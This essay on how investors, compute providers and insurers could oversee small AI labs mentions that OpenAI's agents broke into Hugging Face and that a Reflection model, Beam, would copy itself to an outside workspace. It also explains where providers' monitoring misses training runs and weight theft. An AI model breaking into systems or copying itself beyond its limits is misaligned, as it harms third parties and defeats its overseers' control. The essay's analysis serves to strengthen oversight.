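Rights to information and vetoes are of little use if investors lose interest once they have invested. In *The Impact of Venture Capital Monitoring*, Bernstein, Giroud and Townsend used new airline routes to measure the effect of investors' attention. A new direct flight makes visits easier for reasons unrelated to the startup. In 1988, for example, Delta began flying directly between Boston and Salt Lake City, so an investor near Boston could visit a drug company in Salt Lake City without changing planes in Chicago. Simply comparing closely watched startups with neglected ones would be misleading, because investors may spend the most time on companies that are already doing well.

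The three economists compared the change at companies with a new, faster route to the change at companies without one:

effect = (after − before, with a new route) − (after − before, without one)

The study covered 22,986 American companies between 1977 and 2006 and allowed for changes in the local economy at both ends of each airline route. For 1,131 pairs of a company and an investor, a new route shortened the round trip by about two hours on average. Those companies then produced 3.1% more patents, and each patent received 5.8% more citations. Their chance of going public or being sold for a substantial sum in a given year rose by 1.4 percentage points. The effects came mainly from lead investors, who usually do most of the monitoring. In a survey of 306 venture investors, 86% agreed that direct flights increase the time investors spend at companies.

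These effects are modest, but the design makes it hard to attribute them to investors picking winners. They concern innovation and sales, though, and an investor who helps a company go public sooner might also press it to release a model sooner. If a two-hour saving changes how much attention a company gets, investors' time must be scarce, and reading a long safety report would take time from their other work.

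About 60% of the venture capitalists whom Gornall and his colleagues surveyed said they were in touch with a new company at least once a week. They reported giving strategic guidance to 87% of their companies and helping to hire board members at 58%. None of the services listed in the survey concerned harm to the public. Gornall also cites a finding that only about a third of venture-backed companies still have a founder as chief executive when they go public. Replacing a founder is therefore normal at companies where investors have the votes.

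### Uber and WeWork

Investors have also pushed out founders whose shares carried extra votes. In February 2017 Susan Fowler, a former Uber engineer, wrote that the company had ignored her reports of sexual harassment. Newspapers then revealed that Uber had used software to evade officials, and the self-driving car company Waymo sued it over trade secrets. In June five large investors, including the venture firm Benchmark, demanded in a letter that co-founder Travis Kalanick resign as chief executive. He resigned the same day but kept his board seat and a large block of votes.

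Benchmark sued Kalanick that August. It claimed that he had hidden serious problems from investors in 2016, when they let him fill three extra board seats. If the claim was right, Benchmark lacked information it needed even though one of its partners sat on Uber's board at the time.

Private investors valued WeWork, which rents out office space, at $47 billion in January 2019. Its prospectus, published that August, disclosed that it was making heavy losses and that its chief executive, Adam Neumann, held shares with 20 votes each and leased it buildings he partly owned. Within weeks the expected valuation had fallen below $20 billion, and WeWork postponed its planned sale of shares to the public. It was running short of cash, and it also lost access to a $6 billion loan that depended on the sale. SoftBank, its largest investor, pressed Neumann to leave, and he resigned as chief executive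 on 24 September, even though he had enough votes to replace the board.

Neumann had the votes to control WeWork, but the company still needed investors' money. SSI's founders are much less exposed to that pressure because their company has large cash reserves. At both WeWork and Uber, investors acted only after the damage was known. Uber could still improve its conduct under new management, but a lab that replaced its founder could not recover leaked model weights.

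### Why investors in small labs rarely ask

The Information reported in 2025 that investors were competing hard to fund AI startups. According to Goodwin, founders in the most competitive rounds now ask for control of the board, narrower investor vetoes, and their own vetoes over later financings and the dismissal of executives. A founder with a veto over later financings could turn away an investor who wanted safety terms. Goodwin adds that these deals are a small part of the market and that most startups still accept the usual terms. The small labs are among the exceptions, and their founders often have the most bargaining power in the first large round, before there is a model to test.

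Investors disagree about whether to accept deals that let a founder win every board vote. Nnamdi Okike of 645 Ventures told Garfinkle that few investors would, because the other directors would have no say in major decisions. Don Butler of Thomvest Ventures could see the logic, since a large company would probably pay one or two billion dollars for Murati's team even if the startup failed. Investors could therefore expect their money back and had a chance of owning part of the next Google. An investor who thinks this way has little reason to examine a lab's safety tests.

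Venture funds depend on a few very large successes. In the survey by Gornall and his colleagues, 9% of past investments had returned more than ten times the money and 24% had lost money. Some invented numbers show how this affects a fund's view of safety. A fund pays $100 million for a tenth of a lab that has a 10% chance of being worth $50 billion and is otherwise worthless. An outside evaluation would delay the launch and reduce that chance to 9%. Without the evaluation, there is a 1% chance of an accident that ruins the lab and does $100 billion of damage to other people. The fund's expected return is then

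with the evaluation: 0.09 × $5 billion = $450 million

without it: 0.99 × 0.10 × $5 billion = $495 million

The fund gains $45 million by skipping the evaluation, while other people face an expected loss of $1 billion. The fund would prefer the evaluation only if the chance of an accident were above 10%. It can lose no more than the $100 million it invested, however large the damage.

An investor may still care about its reputation, or not want to fund something dangerous. But no small lab is publicly known to have accepted a safety condition in a funding round in 2025 or 2026. A lab may have done so privately, since such contracts are usually secret, but it would have had some reason to tell its customers.

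No investor in Thinking Machines, Reflection or SSI appears to have publicly asked for new safeguards since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. *For Startups Facing the AI Safety Uproar, Cybersecurity Looms Larger* (Dotan, Weber and colleagues, 2026) found that startup founders mainly saw a cybersecurity problem and the large labs saw a market for defensive tools.

The investor criticism that did appear was about Anthropic, a much larger company. SOC Investment Group, which works with union pension funds, wrote to prospective investors on 10 November to urge caution about Anthropic's stock-market listing. *SOC Investment Group urges Anthropic to delay $2 trillion IPO* reports that the group had called for a delay over safety concerns. The group also asked Goldman Sachs, one of the banks handling the share sale, to postpone it. Anthropic went public on 19 November.

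### Investors with wider interests

Pension funds have more reason than venture funds to care about harm to outsiders. A large pension fund owns small parts of thousands of companies, so an attack on hospitals or power grids would hurt much of its portfolio. In the invented example, skipping the evaluation gains the lab's owners $450 million in total and costs everyone else $1 billion. A pension fund that owned the same small share of the lab as of everything else would want the evaluation.

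Pension funds mostly invest in startups through venture funds and have no direct dealings with a lab. Some already use side letters with venture funds to avoid investing in tobacco or weapons. Pension funds could also use these letters to require venture funds to ask every lab for an external evaluation. There is little sign of demand for this. Most of the venture capitalists Gornall and his colleagues surveyed believed their investors cared mainly about absolute returns. Hornstein's *An Anthropic Windfall Could Await State Pension Funds* reports that some of the biggest public pension plans also stood to profit from Anthropic's listing.

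Sovereign wealth funds, which invest a state's money, can deal with a lab directly. Singapore's GIC co-led an Anthropic funding round, according to MoneyWeek's *Anthropic kicks off its IPO process*. A fund of that size could insist on a side letter, though its government might care more about access to the technology. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that capital can price the risk but "more often prices the speed".

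If a small lab goes public, its new shareholders may not gain much control. Anthropic's founders kept 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can appoint four of the seven directors, but the legal scholar Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule giving the board the final say on a dangerous release. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, thinks the filing does show who can pause a release, and urges investors to test whether that authority would survive a missed revenue target. Investors in a small lab could ask the same question before they invest.

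### Who gets the models if a lab fails

Bankruptcy takes away much of a founder's control. A bankrupt American company needs a court's approval to sell its main assets, and creditors have a claim on the money before stockholders do. A failed lab's assets could include unreleased model weights, training data and users' conversations. Unless the court or the sale agreement required otherwise, a buyer could ignore the lab's safety framework and publish weights the lab had kept private.

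American bankruptcy law restricts sales of personal data that would violate a company's own privacy policy, but it has no similar rule for model weights. An investor's veto over a release would probably not bind someone who bought the weights, because a bankrupt company can often abandon a contract and leave the other side with a claim for money. A lender with a legal claim on the weights would have more influence over who bought them, but would mainly want the highest price. A lab could agree with its lenders that any buyer must accept its limits on release, but it would have to do so while it still had money.

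## What compute providers can see and stop

A small lab with money spends much of it on chips. Reflection AI's contracts with SpaceX and Nebius would cost about $7.3 billion if they ran to full term. Investors had put nearly $2.6 billion into the company by July 2026, according to CFi.CN's *Reflection签10亿美元Nebius算力大单 锁定英伟达最新芯片* (2026), and in June it was reportedly in talks to raise another $2.5 billion. A company that runs the chips can stop a training run by switching them off, which no evaluator and hardly any investor can do.

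### A few suppliers behind each lab

Training a model near the frontier takes thousands of the newest chips in one data center with enough electricity to run them. Few companies can rent out a cluster that large, and most of them mainly use Nvidia's chips. Nvidia has also invested in all three small Western labs.

| Lab | Supplier | What the lab gets | Price | Nvidia's investments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
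| SSI | Nvidia | Vera Rubin systems, about ten times its earlier compute | not disclosed | reportedly $5 billion in SSI |
| Thinking Machines | Nvidia | at least one gigawatt of Vera Rubin systems | not disclosed | a "significant" sum in Thinking Machines |
| Reflection | SpaceX | GB300 chips in Memphis | $150 million a month | about $800 million in Reflection |
| Reflection | Nebius | Nvidia's latest chips | over $1 billion | Reflection, as above, and $2 billion in Nebius |

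Reflection's monthly payments to SpaceX run from 1 July 2026 through 2029, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX lands $6.3bn compute deal with Reflection AI* (2026). The 42 payments total $6.3 billion. Reflection announced the monthly price itself, the Chinese financial journalist 杨 reported in *SpaceX与Reflection AI签署数十亿美元算力供应协议*. Reuters' *AI startup Reflection signs over $1 billion computing deal with Nebius* (2026) carried Reflection's July statement confirming the Nebius contract. Forlini (2026) still listed both deals in October, in *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam*.

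Reflection may not end up paying SpaceX the full $6.3 billion, because either company can end the deal with 90 days' notice after the first three months. Reflection has probably committed to only about six months of payments, or $900 million. If SpaceX ends the deal, Reflection could have as little as 90 days to find other chips.

SSI used to rely mainly on Google's TPU chips, according to 卜's *前OpenAI首席科学家获英伟达"重仓"，安全超级智能迎来算力飞跃*. Google's parent company, Alphabet, is an SSI investor, and Google competes with SSI through its Gemini models. In July 2026 SSI turned to Nvidia, which called its investment "substantial" without giving a figure (NVIDIA, 2026). *傳輝達砸 50 億美元，投資 OpenAI 共同創辦人新創公司* (TechNews, 2026) repeated a Reuters report of $5 billion, and *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) cited a Bloomberg estimate of several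 billion.

Thinking Machines made a similar deal with Nvidia in March, with delivery due to start in early 2027. One gigawatt is half of what SpaceX hopes its whole Memphis site will eventually draw. Nvidia's interests overlap even more in the Nebius contract, because it makes the chips and owns shares in both Nebius and the customer. Nvidia invested $2 billion in Nebius, according to CFi.CN.

### What Nvidia saw at SSI

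SSI shows almost nobody its research, but Nvidia entered a partnership with it "after obtaining rare access into the company's closely guarded research", according to their joint statement. This suggests that a secretive lab can open its work to an outsider when it wants something in return.

The statement does not mention a safety review. It also leaves out who looked at the research, for how long, and whether they asked about dangerous abilities or the protection of the model's weights. They may have asked, but the public has no reason to assume they did.

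Such a review would have been well timed, because SSI was about to increase its compute roughly tenfold. A reviewer could have tested SSI's current models, checked its security and asked which results would make SSI pause before using the larger cluster. Nvidia could request another review each time it delivers more chips.

Nvidia would be a poor choice to carry out the review, though, because it sells more chips if SSI's methods work at a larger scale, which is presumably what its engineers wanted to find out. The deal also gives Nvidia SSI's help in designing future chips. An external evaluator bound to the same secrecy could do the review instead, and would need to know less about how SSI built its models than Nvidia's engineers probably did.

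Nvidia's bargaining power is also greatest before delivery. In August 2025, responding to American and Chinese officials' interest in remote controls for chips, Nvidia said its chips contain no kill switches. It has not announced who will own and operate SSI's new computer. If SSI or a third company does, Nvidia could withhold later deliveries or support, but it could not turn off the chips it had already sold. A company that leases out its chips, such as SpaceX, keeps the power to turn them off for as long as the lease lasts.

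### What a provider sees without reading customer data

*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Lennart Heim, Tim Fist and colleagues, describes how cloud companies could help regulate AI. It argues that providers can use information they largely already have to tell how much compute a customer's job uses, and whether the job is training a model or running a finished one (inference), for example to answer users' questions.

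| What the provider sees | What it suggests | Why it may mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Identity of the customer | Who is responsible for the work | The real user may be behind a reseller or shell company |
| Payment | The scale of the customer's plans | A long lease costs the same in busy and idle months |
| Number and type of chips, and their connections | The largest training run the customer could attempt | The customer may use the chips for inference |
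| Duration and electricity use | Weeks of steady, heavy load suggest training | A popular model can also keep chips busy all day |
| Volume of network traffic | Constant exchange among thousands of chips suggests pretraining | Reinforcement learning looks more like inference |

Training has become harder to distinguish from customer use since 2024. During reinforcement learning, a model spends much of its time producing answers, as it does when serving customers. Beam probably used nearly twice as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, so a provider that looked only for the traffic pattern of pretraining could miss most of the training.

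Network traffic could also help a provider notice a theft. At two bytes per parameter, Inkling's 975 billion parameters take up about 2 terabytes, which a connection of 100 gigabits per second could carry out of the building in under three minutes. The provider would see the transfer's size and destination, but if the lab had encrypted the data, the provider couldn't see the contents and might not be able to tell a stolen model from a backup.

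How much a provider sees also depends on what it sells. Thinking Machines runs customers' training jobs on Tinker, so it handles their data and can look for misuse. A company that rents out a whole hall of machines may leave the customer to install and run nearly all the software. The provider then knows about power, cooling, faults and network traffic, but little about what happens inside each machine.

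### How large Inkling's training would look

The usual compute formula gives about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP for Inkling's pretraining. Suppose that each chip does 10^15 useful operations a second, which is about 40% of the peak speed of a GB300. Then

(1.1 × 10^25) ÷ 10^15 = 1.1 × 10^10 chip-seconds

or about 3 million chip-hours. That would keep 4,000 chips busy for a month, and a provider renting out 4,000 connected chips could hardly fail to notice.

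The same run could go unnoticed on a much larger lease, even if the customer did not try to hide it. At an assumed price of $4 per chip-hour, Inkling's pretraining would cost about $12 million. At that price, the $150 million a month that Reflection pays SpaceX would rent about 51,000 chips, which could do the work in roughly 60 hours if they ran as efficiently as the chips used for Inkling. Reflection's bill would not change, because it pays the same amount every month. To notice the run before it ended, SpaceX would have to monitor electricity use or traffic daily and know what to look for.

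Providers also have to guess how efficiently a customer uses its chips. If the true figure lies between 20% and 50% of peak speed, the estimate of total compute could be off by a factor of up to 2.5. A provider could still spot a run ten times the size of Inkling's, but it could not reliably tell whether a customer had slightly exceeded a legal limit.

### What stays hidden

A provider could not tell from any of this information whether a model can help someone make a virus or break into a hospital's computers. Two training runs of the same size would look much the same from outside even if only one lab had removed dangerous material from its data. Moonshot's attempt to weaken Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking skills, for example, would have barely changed the company's chip use.

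Test results are even harder for a provider to see, because the most important tests can use very little compute. Reflection needed at most 320 simulated work sessions to discover that Beam would copy itself to an outside workspace, and those sessions would not have noticeably changed the lab's compute use for the month. A provider will learn about such a result only if the lab shares it or somebody leaks it.

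Once a lab publishes a model's weights, the lab's compute provider can no longer track the model. Anyone can run Inkling on four Nvidia B300 chips, an order too small to stand out at a large cloud company, and Inkling 2 Mini runs on a laptop. A provider that wants to prevent an unsafe open release has to act before the lab uploads the weights. The provider's records won't show when an upload is coming, so the lab must be required to tell the provider in advance.

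### Asking for evidence, setting terms and suspending service

Asking for evidence is the mildest step a provider can take, and probably the most useful. Before it signs a lease or adds chips to one, it could ask for the lab's safety framework, latest external evaluation and a description of its security. SpaceX and Nebius could each have asked Reflection for these in the summer of 2026, when it was buying capacity quickly, but neither is publicly known to have done so. *Reflection signs a $1bn AI compute deal with Nebius* (Constantin, 2026) described the Nebius deal as Reflection's second large purchase within a month.

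A compute provider can write continuing safety obligations into its terms of use. Cloud contracts already forbid customers from breaking the law, spreading malware or attacking other systems. A provider could also require a lab to report serious incidents within a few days, complete an outside evaluation before publishing weights, and give notice of any training run above an agreed size. The provider could impose these terms without the board seat or special class of shares that an investor would need.

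Suspending service is much quicker than a lawsuit or a vote, if the contract allows it. Ordinary termination with 90 days' notice is too slow for an emergency. On the assumptions above, a lab with 51,000 chips could repeat Inkling's pretraining 36 times before the notice ran out. To cut off service immediately, the provider needs a separate clause that lists the grounds, such as evidence that someone is stealing the weights or that a model is operating outside the lab's control.

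Even an immediate shutdown may not last, because labs save copies of a model as they train it and can continue from the last copy once they find other chips. A shutdown might also take away chips the lab needs to run its monitoring software or to give customers a safe older model. A provider could first freeze new capacity or cut off one model's internet access, and keep a full shutdown for the worst cases.

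### Proposals to make oversight a duty

Heim, Fist and colleagues wanted governments to make part of this compulsory. They proposed that compute providers secure the systems on which models run, keep records of large customers, verify what those customers do, and act against violations. In 2023, Janet Egan and Heim had proposed a know-your-customer scheme for the largest users of compute, modelled on the checks banks make.

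The most direct attempt to apply this to American labs was California's Senate Bill 1047. It would have required operators of large clusters to identify any customer renting enough compute to train a model covered by the bill, and to ask whether the customer intended to do so. Operators would also have needed the ability to promptly shut down everything that customer was running. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, and the narrower law that California passed a year later left these duties out. They probably would not have applied to the first Inkling anyway, because its pretraining used only about a tenth of the compute in the bill's main threshold.

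Federal efforts have concentrated on foreign customers. An executive order of January 2021 told the Commerce Department to propose identity checks for them, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) did so. According to the law firm Blank Rome, the proposal had three main parts. American cloud companies and their foreign resellers would have to verify their foreign customers' identities. The department could restrict service to particular foreign persons or places. Cloud companies would also have to report foreign persons they knew were training large models with abilities useful for cyberattacks.

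The department's Bureau of Industry and Security pointed out that other industries already make similar checks. Cloud companies were less enthusiastic. One trade group, the i2Coalition, responded in *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024). Most of its members are small or medium-sized businesses, for which a formal identification programme is a heavier burden than for Amazon or Microsoft. A rule limited to very large clusters would spare most of them, but it would do less to stop ordinary hackers, who were the original concern.

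The requirement to report AI training came from a second executive order, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AI policy database AGORA, still listed the rule as a proposal in March 2025. The Department of Commerce does not appear to have issued a final version since.

The bureau also prepared a newer rule to replace parts of a January 2025 framework for exporting American AI technology. It sent the final text to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it about two weeks later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). It is unclear whether the text included any duties for cloud companies.

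Congress has got further with the Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed on 12 January 2026. Export controls restrict the sale of advanced chips to China, but they do not clearly cover a Chinese company that rents the same chips over the internet. The bill's sponsors say the Commerce Department has no authority to require a licence for this (Senator McCormick's office, 2025). According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the bill would let the government extend export controls to remote access that could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

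The bill would give the department a new power and let it decide how to use it. The advocacy group FDD Action (2026) wants know-your-customer checks to be included. The think tank IAPS warns in its brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that the Senate's version defines cloud services too narrowly. Freshfields reported in *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) that the bill was still moving through Congress at the end of July.

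Even if the bill becomes law, it will have little effect on the companies in the table above. Like the 2024 proposal, it covers foreign customers, and Thinking Machines, SSI and Reflection are American. Moonshot would be affected if it rented American chips. A provider's checks on the three American labs still depend on its contracts with them.

### Has a provider ever cut off a lab?

No compute provider appears to have publicly suspended an AI developer because of what its models could do. The nearest thing to a threat came in May 2026, when SpaceX leased a data centre to Anthropic and Elon Musk wrote on X that SpaceX could take its chips back if Anthropic's AI did anything to "harm humanity". Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*, noted that this condition was not in the companies' press release and may not be in the contract.

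SpaceX may not need such a clause to leave. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reports that, according to SpaceX's securities filing, either party can end the agreement with 90 days' notice. Musk later described the deal as a lease of about six months. The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease* explained that a short term lets SpaceX take the chips back if its model, Grok, needs them. SpaceX could cut off a safe lab for this commercial reason.

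A harm clause would matter mainly because it could work faster. Musk's version doesn't define harm, name an outside judge or set out a procedure. The investor Gene Munster told Roytburg that the wording matters less than the person applying it, since Musk can change his mind. Musk had called Anthropic "evil" three months before leasing it the data centre.

Cloud companies have cut off other kinds of customer. Amazon stopped hosting the social network Parler in January 2021, with about a day's notice, over posts that encouraged violence. Parler was offline for around a month until it found another host.

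Microsoft's dealings with an Israeli military intelligence unit are closer to what a compute provider would face. In August 2025 the *Guardian* reported that the unit was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft reviewed its own business records, without reading the customer's data, and found evidence that supported parts of the report. In September it disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services. The *Guardian* reported that the unit had already moved the recordings elsewhere.

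The case supports the claim that a provider can act on its own records alone. But Microsoft started looking because journalists had told it what to look for, and the customer had apparently left by the time it acted. A provider to a small lab would probably also need a tip from an employee or an evaluator, and would have to act before the weights were public.

### When the supplier is an investor, a creditor or a rival

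A provider usually earns more when a lab trains more, which makes it harder to trust with oversight. Nvidia gains from SSI's success both through its stake in the company and through chip sales. A provider that lets a lab pay late also becomes its creditor, and will want the lab to launch a product to earn the money it owes.

The conflict may be weaker for a compute provider with many customers. SpaceX receives $1.25 billion a month from Anthropic, $920 million from Google and $150 million from Reflection. If SpaceX chose to suspend Reflection, it would risk about 6% of that income. An analyst told Roytburg that Musk would not want billions of dollars' worth of chips standing idle, but while chips are scarce, SpaceX could soon find another customer for them.

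However, giving SpaceX that power without conditions would be strange, because it also develops Grok. A compute provider could use a safety clause to delay a rival's model, and could learn the rival's secrets by demanding its test results. Andrew Moore, who used to run Google's cloud AI business, told Roytburg that whoever controls the data centre currently controls what people can do with AI. A lab's founders would have good reason to refuse such a clause if the provider alone judged when it applied.

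The compute provider could keep the power to suspend a lab's access while an external evaluator judges whether the lab has met the agreed conditions. The evaluator would read the evidence and tell the provider only whether the conditions were met. The contract would list the few findings that justify a suspension, and an arbitrator could review any suspension within days. Banks do something roughly similar when they report suspicious payments and leave the investigation to the authorities. The provider would still have to act alone if it saw someone stealing a model, but that is a question of fact, and the provider would have little to gain from lying about it.

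### Labs that use several clouds

Reflection already rents from two companies, so neither can see all of its work. If it split a run of 3 million chip-hours equally between them, each provider would see 1.5 million and might report nothing. A lab could also buy its own chips, or use a provider outside the reach of American law. Nebius, for instance, is a European company.

Splitting pretraining between distant buildings is difficult because the chips must constantly exchange updates, which is slower over long distances. Reinforcement learning is easier to split because copies of a model can attempt tasks in several places and send back only the results. This complicates oversight, especially since reinforcement learning may use more compute than pretraining.

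A contract can deal with some of this by requiring the lab to name its other compute providers and let them compare its totals. A regulator that received reports from every provider could compare the totals without relying on the lab. Labs also have few alternative providers. A lab that lost 50,000 of the newest chips would struggle to replace them in a week, and other providers would want to know why it was looking. But if only one provider insisted on safety terms, labs might choose its competitors, which is a reason to prefer a common rule over voluntary clauses.

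If such a rule applied only to rented chips, it would restrict Reflection but not its largest competitors. Google and SpaceX train models in data centres they own, so no provider could cut them off. Lawmakers could give owners of large clusters the same duties for their own training and have an outside body check the records. Until they do, small labs can fairly complain that the rule favours larger companies, but their founders are also the most likely to face no other check.

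## What insurers can require

Investors and compute providers usually earn more when a lab trains more. An insurer that covers a lab's accidents loses money when a model does harm, so it has a reason to want safer models. But the insurer pays only up to the policy limit, so it has no such reason to prevent losses above it, and insurers so far sell AI developers little cover for large-scale harm to other people.

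### From the application form to the claim

An insurer questions a company before deciding whether to offer it cover, on what conditions and at what price. It could ask a small lab for its test results, its incident log and the name of the person who can refuse a release. The lab would have good reason to answer truthfully, because an insurer can often refuse a claim or cancel the policy if the customer misstated something important.

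An insurer can also inspect a lab, which might mean sending specialists to attack a model before its release. It can require practices such as an external evaluation before the lab publishes any weights, and charge careful labs less. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) describes how insurers have used such tools in other industries. Cristian Trout works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that sells AI insurance, but finished the research for the article before joining.

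An insurer that objects to a release can only withdraw its cover, and American law does not generally require AI developers to be insured. But large customers and lenders often ask for proof of insurance, and experienced people rarely join a board that has no liability insurance for its directors. A lab that wanted an independent director would therefore probably need such a policy. Before selling it, the insurer could ask whether the board sees test results before each release.

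One weakness of oversight by insurers is that policies usually last a year. An insurer that asked questions only at renewal could have missed all four models that Thinking Machines released between July and November 2026. To avoid this, the insurer would need a policy term that requires the company to give notice before each release.

### The policies a small lab probably holds

None of the small labs has published its insurance policies. A company like these would normally buy the four policies in the table, though the wording varies by insurer.

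| Policy | What it mainly pays for | What it often leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Directors' and officers' liability | Claims that directors or executives ran the company badly | Injury and property damage, and proven fraud |
| Technology errors and omissions | Customers' financial losses when a product fails | Injury and property damage, and sometimes products the company gives away |
| Cyber | Costs of a break-in at the company, and claims over leaked data | War, failures of public infrastructure, and possibly acts of the company's own AI agents |
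| General liability | Injury to outsiders and damage to their property | Professional mistakes and, increasingly, generative AI |

*The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a study by the think tank CSIS, reports that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, security chiefs were advised to check how their cyber and technology policies define a "user". If a user has to be an employee or a contractor, the policy may not pay for what an agent did by itself.

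Directors' liability insurance can weaken the duty of oversight because it pays for the directors' lawyers and for many settlements. An insurer that expected to pay more such claims could raise its price. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic disclosed rising costs for this kind of insurance in its prospectus.

If someone used a model to attack a hospital, the patients would have no contract with the lab. General liability insurance is meant to cover injuries to such people, but insurers are now excluding AI from it. The other three policies usually pay only for claims made while they are in force. An insurer could decline to renew after a lab published a dangerous model. The weights would still be in circulation, so a person injured three years later might find that the lab had no insurance.

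### A lab that cannot pay for the harm it causes

A company is "judgment proof" if it cannot pay the full amount a court orders it to pay. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) uses a model of accidents to show that such a company has too little reason to be careful.

The following numbers are illustrative. A lab has $2 billion in assets and a 1% chance, in the coming year, of causing $100 billion of harm to other people. A precaution that costs $100 million would halve that chance to 0.5%. The expected gains are then

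for society: 0.005 × $100 billion = $500 million

for the lab: 0.005 × $2 billion = $10 million

The precaution is worth five times its cost, but the lab would lose $90 million by taking it. A company rich enough to pay the whole $100 billion would take it out of self-interest, so the problem is worse at a small lab than at Google. A high valuation does not solve the problem, because a lab valued at $40 billion could be worth very little the day after a disaster.

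Making the lab liable only if it had been careless would not help either. The lab would then avoid the whole expected payment by taking the precaution, but that payment is only $20 million (1% of $2 billion).

Now suppose that the law requires the lab to carry insurance, and that the insurer charges exactly what it expects to pay out. After a disaster, victims would receive both the insurance money, K, and the lab's assets. The precaution pays for itself when

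0.005 × (K + $2 billion) = $100 million

so K has to be $18 billion. The premium would be $180 million a year without the precaution and $90 million with it. That saving, plus the $10 million from the lab's own reduced risk, just covers the cost.

No insurer sells a single AI developer close to this much cover. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million for new AI risks, one sixtieth of what the example requires. Among specialist insurers, AIUC offers at most $50 million per customer and Armilla at most $25 million. Even if AIUC priced its largest policy perfectly, a $100 million precaution would lower this lab's premium by only $250,000.

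The $100 billion figure is high but not outlandish. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report by insurance professionals and AI researchers, uses a disaster of about that size as its worst case. Trout puts the global cost of the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack at roughly $10 billion. If the disaster were smaller but equally likely, the lab would need the same amount of cover to justify the same precaution, as long as the harm was at least $20 billion.

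An insurer can reward a precaution only if it can see whether the lab took it. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) found that insurance requirements tend to improve safety when insurers can observe a company's care and weaken it when they cannot. Suppose a lab has a 1% chance of causing $1 billion of harm and could halve that chance for $4 million. Without insurance, the lab would take the precaution because it would reduce its expected liability by $5 million. With full cover at a fixed premium, the precaution would save the lab nothing, so it would have no financial reason to take it.

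### How insurers are excluding AI

Many American insurers use standard policy wording from the Insurance Services Office, part of the data company Verisk. In January 2026, the office introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. According to the law firm Fenwick, the broad version removes coverage for injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation, from general liability policies. A narrower version, *Exclusion* (2025), removes only the coverage for personal and advertising injury.

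Verisk's general liability exclusions for generative AI would apply to what a small lab makes. *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from the insurance agents' association Big “I”, quotes a definition that includes any machine-learning system that can create text, images, audio, video or code. The insurer W. R. Berkley wrote its own, broader exclusion for claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a defendant could lose its cover if a plaintiff merely alleged that AI was used.

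CSIS reports that by September 2026 more than 60 insurance groups had asked state regulators for permission to use AI exclusions, and that regulators had approved over 80% of the requests. Insurers don't have to use the exclusions once they are approved, and AIG said it had no current plans to use its own. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reported in September that most insurers' policies still did not mention AI. By mid-November, *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported that exclusions were spreading through general liability and errors and omissions policies. Verisk is also drafting exclusions for AI agents.

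A policy that does not mention AI may still cover it. Trout and colleagues estimate that over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents comes from such policies, for which insurers charge nothing extra. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* notes that some people in the industry think warnings about this exposure are overblown and part of a campaign to sell new products. AIUC, which employs Trout, sells such products. The insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey are also unworried, because existing policies already pay some AI claims and they expect a separate market to grow as it did for cyber risks.

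A small lab would be unwise to rely on an insurance policy that doesn't mention AI. In February 2026 a Delaware judge ruled that more than 20 of Meta's insurers had no duty to defend it against thousands of claims that its social media products were addictive. Such a policy is also worse for oversight than one that explicitly covers or excludes AI, because an insurer that does not know it is covering a model will not ask how the lab tested it.

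### What the specialists sell

Munich Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers, has sold AI performance cover since 2018. It agrees with the customer on a target, such as an error rate, and pays if the model misses it. It evaluated one AI tool for screening mortgages before insuring it. Armilla covers models that underperform, generate false information or break regulations.

AIUC comes closest to acting as an inspector. It launched in July 2025, and its founders include a former Anthropic employee and METR's former chief operating officer (Fortune, 2025). To buy its insurance, a company must meet AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, and outside testers check the company's systems every quarter. The voice company ElevenLabs became a customer in February 2026.

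These policies mainly suit businesses that sell or use AI products. A buyer of ElevenLabs' software wants to know whether its agent will leak data or promise a refund the company doesn't offer. A small lab that builds its own generative models could get cover from AXA XL for poisoned training data, some infringement claims and breaches of the European Union's AI Act. None of these policies would cover much of the losses if outsiders used an open model to start an epidemic.

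No developer is publicly known to have bought cover for that kind of catastrophe. Anthropic's prospectus warned that the cost of a catastrophic incident could exceed what insurers can pay, Sellers reports, and insurance did not fully cover the company's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. OpenAI and Anthropic have both reportedly considered setting up a captive, an insurer owned by its only customer. A captive can help a rich company put money aside, but its managers answer to the company they are supposed to check. A small lab may not be able to afford one.

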